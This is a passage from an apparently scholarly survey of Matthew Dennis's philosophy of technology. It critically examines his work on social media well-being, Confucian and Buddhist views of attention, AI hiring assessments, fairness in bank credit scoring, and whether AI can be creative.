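Dennis argues from the assumption that social media harms people and is hard to resist. He admits that researchers dispute the extent of the harm and that findings on addiction are mixed. The Happiness Research Institute in Copenhagen reported in 2015 that people who spent more time online were less satisfied with their lives. In a second study, shortly before the pandemic, it found that what people did online mattered more than how long they did it, and that posting was better for them than passive scrolling. Dennis points out that people with active lives may simply have more to post about, so this finding may not show that posting helps.

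Several experiments have since found that social media use slightly lowers well-being on average. The effect varies widely between people and between kinds of use. In *Determinants of digital well-being*, Mayiwar, Asutay and colleagues (2025) likewise note that digital media benefit some people and not others, and they try to identify the traits that explain the difference.

Google's own figures are more awkward for Dennis. In 2019 the company described a study of 95,000 users, a third of whom had used one of its well-being tools in the past year. It said app timers helped people keep to their goals 97% of the time, and that turning the screen grey before bedtime cut night-time use by 27%. If these figures are right, self-regulation often works. Dennis replies only that people who have used these tools, himself included, may be sceptical.

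There are better reasons for caution. Google was assessing its own products, people who set a timer have already decided to cut down, and someone can keep to a generous limit without changing any habit. These concerns justify an independent study, but they do not show that timers fail.

The evidence supports Dennis's view that screen time is a poor measure of well-being, but not his statement that moderation is "beyond the volition of most users". Elsewhere in the same article he relies only on the weaker claim that social media is addictive for a minority, which is enough for his main conclusion. Many countries restrict gambling even though most gamblers can stop. But a law that protects a minority might be quite different from a redesign of every platform for everyone, and Dennis does not say which he wants.

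### Emotions on social media

If what people do online matters more than how long they spend there, a theory of digital well-being has to explain how those activities affect them. In *Emotions and Digital Well-Being*, Steinert and Dennis (2022) address this using the idea of an affordance, a possibility for action that an object offers to a particular user. A stick offers support to someone with an injured leg and a weapon to someone under attack. Steinert and Dennis define emotional affordances as features of social media, in relation to its users, that make an emotion or emotional behaviour more likely.

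They describe four things that platforms make easy: expressing emotions, sharing them, consuming emotional content and evaluating what others post. In 2016, for example, Facebook added buttons for love, laughter, sadness and anger alongside its "like" button. A user can now show anger with one click, but no button fits remorse or embarrassment, and a short post leaves little room to explain them. Posts with moral and emotional language also spread further than others, so users see a lot of outrage. Outrage can unite a group behind a worthwhile cause, but when it is constant, the group may no longer be able to tell which causes are worth pursuing.

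The affordances also reinforce one another. Notifications draw people back to the platform, where they may come to envy other users' holidays and muscular bodies. They learn what to admire from the number of likes. In one brain-imaging study, teenagers were more likely to like a photograph that already had many likes, and seeing many likes activated brain circuits that also respond to chocolate. Affordances depend on the user as well as the technology. Disabled people, for instance, often report being abused for posts that would have earned an able-bodied user praise.

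The article also gives a clearer account of well-being than Dennis gave in 2021. Hedonists equate well-being with pleasure and the absence of pain. Steinert and Dennis prefer a eudaimonic account, in which a person lives well by pursuing what she values, even when this is unpleasant. Guilt can lead her to apologise, for example, and dissatisfaction can lead her to change jobs. They conclude that designers have aimed too much at pleasure and should aim at flourishing, which includes some painful emotions.

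This diagnosis is only partly convincing. Anger and envy are unpleasant, so a company that wanted to maximise its users' pleasure would hardly promote them. The pursuit of engagement better explains why platforms do, because both pleasure and outrage keep people on a platform. Steinert and Dennis do say that companies encourage short-term pleasure for profit, but they also suggest that designing for flourishing would help platforms retain users. They offer no evidence for this, and it may be false, since a platform that helped the piano student return to her piano would lose three hours of her attention every evening.

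They also give designers an aim but few instructions, though their analysis suggests some changes, such as more space for replies and less prominent like counts. Intimate conversation online can give people support and strengthen friendships, so designers could test whether such changes encourage it.

### Confucian ethics and the limits of individual accounts

All of this work still describes well-being mainly as something each user has or lacks alone. Dennis and Elena Ziliotti question this in *Living Well Together Online* (2023). They accept that focusing on individuals helps explain self-regulation, but argue that because social media exists to connect people, this focus leaves out much of what it does.

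They turn to Confucian ethics, in which nobody flourishes alone. People become who they are through their roles as partners, relatives and members of a society, and they can learn to fill these roles better. Suppose a man spends an hour a day in a family group chat. A timer counts this as an hour of screen time. On the Confucian view, what matters is whether the chat helps him to be a good son and brother. Using it to arrange visits to his mother might help, while sending her jokes instead of visiting might not.

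Dennis and Ziliotti ask designers to draw on Confucian ideas about how people cultivate their roles. One objection is that family roles can be oppressive, and some people go online to escape them. A gay teenager in a hostile family may flourish because the internet offers relationships that his family does not. Dennis and Ziliotti reduce this problem by taking inspiration from Confucian ideals without imposing specific Confucian moral views on the design. But once designers set aside Confucian judgments about which roles matter and what they require, they have less guidance about what to build and need another way to tell good relationships from bad ones.

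The approach has attracted further work, including Sta. Maria's doctoral thesis at Delft, *Confucian Philosophy for the Digital Good Life* (2025), which Ziliotti co-supervised. The thesis explores how Confucian philosophy can help people live well with digital technologies.

### Buddhist ethics and the attention economy

Dennis also worked with Gunter Bombaerts, a colleague at Eindhoven, on the attention economy, the business model of capturing and selling human attention as a resource. In 2023 they and seven co-authors criticised what they called the libertarian objection to this model, which is that persuasive technologies stop people from attending to what they choose. They agreed that this harm was real but thought the objection conceded too much, because it still treats attention as a private resource and takes people's preferences as given. Technology can also affect what people want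 and whether they consider what is worth wanting.

The group proposed treating attention as a practice and drew on three parts of the Buddhist eightfold path. Right effort means distinguishing wholesome states of mind from unwholesome ones and encouraging the wholesome ones. Right concentration interrupts the flow of craving, often by returning attention to the breath. Right mindfulness means staying aware of both the present situation and the direction of one's life. For example, a woman who picks up her phone in a queue might notice the impulse, pause and ask whether it serves anything she cares about.

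The Center for Humane Technology had recommended almost the same exercise in 2020, telling people to ask why they were reaching for their devices. Dennis had objected that such advice left too much to the individual. The Buddhist account partly answers this objection because it makes attention a shared concern. Buddhist practitioners rely on a supportive community, and the group wanted a similar "attention ecology" in which people, institutions and technology help one another to attend well. They compared it to a meditation centre, which takes people out of their habitual surroundings. They doubted that mindfulness apps could do much alone, though Dennis had been more hopeful about apps in 2020.

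Another difference concerns effort. In 2021 Dennis wanted platforms that did not require self-regulation, but the group held that a technology that relieves people of the effort of attending cannot support attention as a practice. The two positions are compatible if designers remove exploitative features, such as streaks, and let people do their own reflecting, because people can learn to pay attention without having to resist such features.

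A larger group developed these ideas in *Beyond the attention economy, towards an ecology of attending. A manifesto*, which appeared online in June 2025 and in the 2026 volume of the journal *AI & Society*. Bombaerts and Tom Hannes coordinated and wrote up the text, and Dennis was one of 58 authors, who all contributed ideas or passages over two and a half years. The manifesto is therefore weaker evidence of his own views than the articles he wrote alone.

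The manifesto responds in particular to a European Parliament resolution of December 2023 on the addictive design of online services. Bombaerts and colleagues support measures such as its proposal to switch off attention-seeking features by default, but find them mainly defensive. The resolution protects users as individuals with rights and, like the guidance Dennis criticised in 2021, requires a good deal of self-control from them. It does not challenge what Bombaerts and colleagues regard as the attention economy's underlying ideal, that a good life consists of easy gratification.

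The authors propose replacing this ideal with an "ecology of attending", in which people direct their attention to relieving suffering in the world. They ask designers how technology can help people see themselves as dependent on one another, make them aware of the moral assumptions they already live by, and motivate them to attend to suffering. The authors admit that they do not know the answers, and call for designers, companies and policymakers to work on them together.

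They are also wary of regulation. Governments may lack the necessary knowledge and have poor incentives, as companies do, so even well-meant rules can fail. This is hard to reconcile with Dennis's 2021 argument that only legislation would make companies change. The doubt is reasonable, but it is no reason to prefer voluntary reform, since companies profit from the current system and regulators mostly do not. The manifesto also mentions a proposal that would require more of governments, a right to attention that includes public support for people's ability to concentrate.

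The paternalism that worried Dennis in 2021 is a bigger problem here. Bombaerts and colleagues reply, in effect, that no technology is morally neutral and that the attention economy already promotes its own ideal. That is true, but it does not settle which ideal should replace it. People who disagree about the good life could all accept a rule that switches autoplay off by default, but far fewer would accept a platform that tried to turn their attention towards the suffering of others, however admirable the aim.

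## Artificial intelligence: hiring, credit scoring and creativity

Dennis has worked on the algorithms that employers and banks use to assess people for jobs and loans. People have much less choice about these algorithms than about self-care apps or social networks, which they can usually delete or leave. In 2026 he took up the more theoretical question of whether AI can be creative.

### Hiring

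In 2022 Dennis edited a collection of articles on AI in recruitment and management with Evgeni Aizenberg, a researcher at Delft. Their introduction, *The Ethics of AI in Human Resources* (2022), describes why these AI products attract employers. Unilever's head of human resources said that automated screening had saved about 70,000 hours of interviewing and assessment, and the vendor HireVue claimed a 16% increase in diversity. These are the companies' own figures. Dennis and Aizenberg asked whether the products can predict ability, and pointed out that job seekers and workers have the least power in the matter.

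In *Examining the assumptions of AI hiring assessments* (2023), Aizenberg, Dennis and Jeroen van den Hoven, a philosopher at Delft, argue that AI hiring assessments inherit four assumptions from psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits through tests. The assumptions are that a person's attribute stays the same across time and situations, that it has a true value, that any variation in the results is error, and that a number can express the value meaningfully.

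These assumptions suit physical strength quite well. If a warehouse worker lifts slightly less on Tuesday than on Monday, the average is a good estimate of what she can lift. But someone may work well with one team by taking charge and with another by listening. That variation is part of how he works with others, so treating it as noise discards information the employer needs.

The paper's example is Paul, an imaginary job seeker. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several of his colleagues fell ill, and the rest of the team covered for one another through some tense months. If he tells this story to Michelle, the employer, she can ask questions and he can correct misunderstandings. In an AI interview, he tells it to a camera. The software measures his facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice, and computes scores for teamwork, willingness to learn and conscientiousness. Michelle sees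 his scores next to those of other candidates and may never watch the recording unless Paul ranks near the top. He does not know how the software processed his answer, so he cannot dispute the result.

Aizenberg and colleagues conclude that such scores are not scientifically valid for attributes like teamwork and creativity, whose meaning depends on the situation and the people involved. In practice, "teamwork" comes to mean whatever the test measures. Their ethical conclusion is that the assessment takes away Paul's "autonomy over self-representation", his ability to take part in forming the picture that others have of him. This autonomy differs from privacy in that it protects what people want to show rather than what they want to hide. They regard it as part of human dignity.

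The scientific conclusion is too strong if it means that no score for teamwork could be useful. A score can leave out much of what teamwork means and still help predict who will do well in a particular job. But vendors would have to show that it does, and the paper cites an audit of two personality-assessment tools that found neither reliable enough.

The ethical conclusion doesn't depend on accuracy, since even an accurate score would leave Paul unable to explain himself. But comparing the score to a conversation with Michelle favours human recruiters. If 500 people apply, a recruiter may reject Paul after a glance at his CV, before he can tell anyone his story. Aizenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their approach takes more time and money, especially for jobs with many applicants, and that human interviewers can also reduce people to labels. They still consider it unacceptable to impose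 non-negotiable scores for attributes of this kind. They recommend that employers first work out with job seekers and recruiters what an attribute means in a given job, and only then decide whether to use an algorithm in assessing it.

Later evidence suggests that the scoring may be more harmful than the automated interview. A review of AI recruitment, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), describes an experiment in which Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. The AI interviews led to more job offers, more people starting work and better short-term retention than the human interviews. Human recruiters still evaluated the candidates and made the decisions. This is compatible with the 2023 paper, which leaves room for technology that supports contact between people. Job offers also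 don't measure dignity, since a candidate can get the job without feeling that anyone listened to her.

Other research suggests that the damage to self-representation can begin before any scoring. In *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior*, Goergen, De Bellis and Klesse (2026) report on studies with more than 13,000 participants, in which people who believed an algorithm was judging them emphasised their analytical strengths and played down qualities such as empathy and creativity. In that situation, Paul might leave out the story about his colleagues.

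### Credit scoring and ethics consultancy

Dennis has also helped change an algorithm already in use. In 2019 he contacted Olivia Gambelin about Ethical Intelligence, the consultancy that she and Anna van Oosterzee were founding in Edinburgh. Kelly (2019), in *New Edinburgh Consultancy Looks to Shake Up AI Ethics*, traces the idea to a student society whose discussions of AI ethics had begun to attract commercial interest. The founders wanted to involve philosophers and other outsiders early in the development of technology, and tested their methods on three client projects before the official launch.

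Dennis told 4TU.Ethics that he and other researchers from the consultancy had worked with a major British bank. The bank had noticed that its credit scoring discriminated against people whose first language was not English. Its data on recent immigrants were often incomplete, and the algorithm made unjustified assumptions about whether they would repay. For example, a nurse who repaid several loans in the Philippines before she moved to Leeds might get a low score for her short British credit history because the bank has no record of those loans. The bank would then be treating its missing data as evidence that she is less likely to repay.

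According to Dennis, the consultants and the bank changed the definition of fairness that the algorithm used. He did not give the old and new definitions, although the choice matters. A bank might try to approve the same share of immigrants as of other applicants. This is easy to check, but it could lead to loans that people cannot afford. Or it might try to ensure that immigrants who would repay are refused no more often than other applicants who would repay. That comes closer to addressing the nurse's complaint, but a bank rarely learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Neither definition supplies the missing records, so the bank would also need better data, such as foreign credit histories or rent payments.

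Dennis did not name the bank in the interview. His Eindhoven University of Technology profile lists Royal Bank of Scotland and its owner, NatWest Group, as partners on fairness in credit scoring, so the client was probably one of them. In NatWest Group's *Upholding ethical use of AI and data management*, a member of staff describes a bank-wide programme on the ethical use of AI. But neither Dennis nor the bank appears to have published the new definition or its effect on lending. His own account is therefore the main evidence of what the project did, and he does not say whether more immigrants got credit.

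He found the work rewarding and thought the bank's executives and data scientists really cared whether their algorithms were fair. He believed people were too quick to assume that nobody in industry cares about ethics, or that companies value it only when it is useful to them. But he also advised general caution and said consultants have to keep their ethical integrity constantly in mind.

That integrity is at risk even when everyone is sincere. The client pays the consultant and can usually decide what becomes public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the advice was good or whether the client followed it. A consultant could reduce the problem by agreeing with the client at the start to publish the method and main results.

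### The Intentional Agency Condition

Aizenberg, Dennis and van den Hoven thought a psychometric score could not capture certain attributes, including creativity. In "Creativity Reconsidered" (2026), Dennis, with the philosopher James S. Pearson and the digital ethics researcher Marc Cheong, asks whether a machine can be creative.

The standard definition in psychology requires a creative product to be novel and valuable. Philosophers have objected that the definition includes lucky accidents. Berys Gaut's example is a person who accidentally knocks over a set of paints and produces a painting. The result may be original and worth keeping, but it would be odd to call the spill creative. Many theorists therefore add the condition that only an agent acting on conscious goals can be creative, which Dennis and his co-authors call the Intentional Agency Condition.

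Dennis, Pearson and Cheong think that requiring intention for creativity used to serve a practical purpose. People who call something creative are recommending it as worthy of attention and support, which would be wasted on a lucky accident because it will probably not happen again. Before generative AI, intention was a fairly good sign that a source of new and valuable things would produce more of them. Now AI systems, which the authors assume have no intentions, regularly produce such things.

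### Evidence from ordinary language

To find out whether people already describe AI as creative, the authors used Google's Ngram Viewer to search books published from 1900 to 2022 for "AI creates", "scientist creates" and "painter creates". The frequency of "AI creates" rose sharply from about 2017. They found a similar rise when they searched for the same phrases in News on the Web, a collection of online newspapers and magazines, from 2010 to 2022.

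They acknowledge that some writers may have used the phrase metaphorically, unreflectively or to deny that AI creates anything, and that common usage can be wrong. They conclude only that the language is changing quickly, which makes it harder for defenders of the condition to appeal to settled intuitions.

The counts don't support even this claim. "Creates" often means "causes" or "produces", as in "AI creates jobs" or "AI creates risks", which don't credit AI with creativity. Writers also mentioned AI far more often after 2017, so almost any phrase containing the word would have become more common. The searches stop in 2022, and ChatGPT appeared in late November of that year, so they miss most of the period in which the public has used generative AI. A better study would take sentences about AI-generated work and measure how often writers call the work or the system creative, year by year.

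In several experiments cited in the paper, participants valued a work less, and were less willing to call it creative, if they believed that an AI had made it. Some preferred the AI's work when it was unlabelled or mislabelled. In a study by the philosopher Caterina Moruzzi, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, people attributed much more agency and creativity to humans than to artificial systems. The more agency they saw in a human or system, the more creative they thought it was.

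Dennis and his co-authors treat the effect of labels as a bias and think the Intentional Agency Condition reinforces it. If two people read the same poem and only one of them is told that an AI wrote it, any difference in their ratings cannot come from the poem. But calling that difference a bias assumes that creativity doesn't depend on how a work came about, which is the point their opponents dispute. A spectator who learns that the winner of a marathon took a taxi rightly thinks less of the performance, although the finishing time is the same.

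Usage therefore cannot settle the question by itself. The authors argue that it matters more here than in science, because creativity is a social concept with no hidden nature for researchers to discover. That is plausible, but people would need to use the word consistently, and at present they seem happy to write that AI creates things while withholding credit from the things it creates. The authors need a further reason to follow one habit and correct the other.

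### Denying or accommodating AI creativity

Denialists keep the Intentional Agency Condition and conclude that generative AI is not creative. The psychologist Mark Runco, who helped formulate the standard definition, holds that AI can produce only "artificial creativity". The philosophers Stokes and Paul argue in *Computer creativity is a matter of agency* that real creativity expresses agency, however beautiful an AI system's images are. *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence* reaches a similar conclusion by examining the old objection that computers only follow rules. Artists can also work within strict rules, so rules alone do not prevent creativity. But on this account, rule-bound work is creative only if an agent produces it, and generative AI only appears to be an agent.

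The best reason for this view is that creativity is often an achievement that someone deserves credit for. A composer who cuts a passage because it sounds sentimental has a reason for the change and can take responsibility for it. The person who knocked over the paints did nothing comparable, even if the picture is good.

Some denialists make a weaker argument from chance. *Original Creativity, Associative Creativity, and AI*, an essay on the website of the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, compares AI with a cat that happens to produce a poem. But unlike the cat, an AI system will write another poem on request, and the reader can reasonably expect it to be about as good.

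Denialists also explain why people credit AI at all. According to the programme published by PhilEvents, Charlie Kuppens argued at the 2025 Eindhoven workshop that people do so largely because they see human qualities in it. Dennis and his co-authors cite a survey in which only a small minority thought AI was conscious. The survey does not fully answer Kuppens's argument, since people can respond to a machine as if it had intentions without believing it is conscious.

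Accommodationists, by contrast, look for an account of creativity that includes AI. The psychologist Teresa Amabile thinks judges should not need to know where a product came from to assess it. This is simple, but it would again include the spilled paint. The philosophers Adrian Currie and Derek Turner use the idea of flair to argue that even evolution can be creative. Helliwell concludes in *Can AI create with flair* that AI systems can have flair too, provided that flair requires skill but not understanding.

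Another possibility is to keep the Intentional Agency Condition and question whether AI fails it. *Creativity, Agency, and AI* examines the argument that AI cannot be creative because it cannot act intentionally, and contends that it is less straightforward than it looks. This matters for Dennis's paper too, because if some AI systems do act on goals in the required sense, they are not counterexamples to the condition, and much of the reason for abandoning it disappears.

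### Creativity as an ability

Dennis, Pearson and Cheong have formulated their own proposal in two ways. In one version of the paper, they replace intention with consistency, so that an object is creative if it is novel, valuable and produced by a system that can consistently generate such objects. In the other, they base attributions of creativity on "creative ability", which is grounded in how a system is organised. Neither version counts the spilled paint as creative, because knocking paint over does not reliably produce good paintings.

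Ability is the better of the two ideas because it puts less emphasis on repetition. A novelist who dies after writing one excellent book clearly had an ability, although she never had the chance to show it again. The consistency version can include her only because it counts potential as well as actual consistency. Ability could also explain why people care about intention, since producing something good on purpose is usually evidence of skill, while an unintended success may have been luck.

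Since Dennis and his co-authors made their searches in November 2025, AI has proved major open problems in mathematics. These proofs are plainly novel and valuable, and too numerous to attribute to luck, so they strengthen the case that AI has the kind of ability the authors describe. Stokes and Paul could accept every proof and still deny that the system was creative, because their objection concerns agency. The proofs also do not show whether the systems had conscious goals.

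The authors also have to explain how much organisation creativity requires. The arrangement of a kaleidoscope's mirrors reliably produces new and attractive patterns, but few people would call a kaleidoscope creative. The authors are willing to call evolution creative, so they might accept the kaleidoscope too. Alternatively, they might say that its patterns are not valuable enough. If they want to exclude it because of how it works, they need to say which kinds of organisation count, and a denialist will suggest the kind that agents have.

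Their practical argument for the change is less convincing. They claim that calling AI creative encourages people to invest in it and use it, which leads to more new and valuable things, and that the Intentional Agency Condition discourages such investment and use. They want "creative" to express endorsement, and would reserve praise for human agents. But people invest in many productive things without calling them creative. Farmers pay more for fertile soil, and a company that buys an AI system to design drugs will care mainly about the drugs.

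The authors want to keep the intention condition in some cases. Psychologists who study human creativity need to know that a person, and not a chatbot, filled in their questionnaires. Courts need to establish intention before they can hold anyone responsible for an inventive fraud. Intention also matters when a work is valuable because it expresses what someone feels. Most people would be disappointed to learn that ChatGPT had written a love letter they treasured, just as they would if a friend had written it for the sender. A cure for cancer, by contrast, would be just as valuable if an AI system had discovered it.

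Many works of art are harder to classify. Dennis and his co-authors accept that people value van Gogh's paintings partly because they convey his view of the world and his struggle with life. People read novels and listen to songs for similar reasons, though also for the plot or the tune. If much of art's value comes from expression, much art will still require intention, and the denialists will be right about many of the cases that interest them most. Dennis and his co-authors say that deciding where intention should count is a pressing task, and that they have only sketched an answer.
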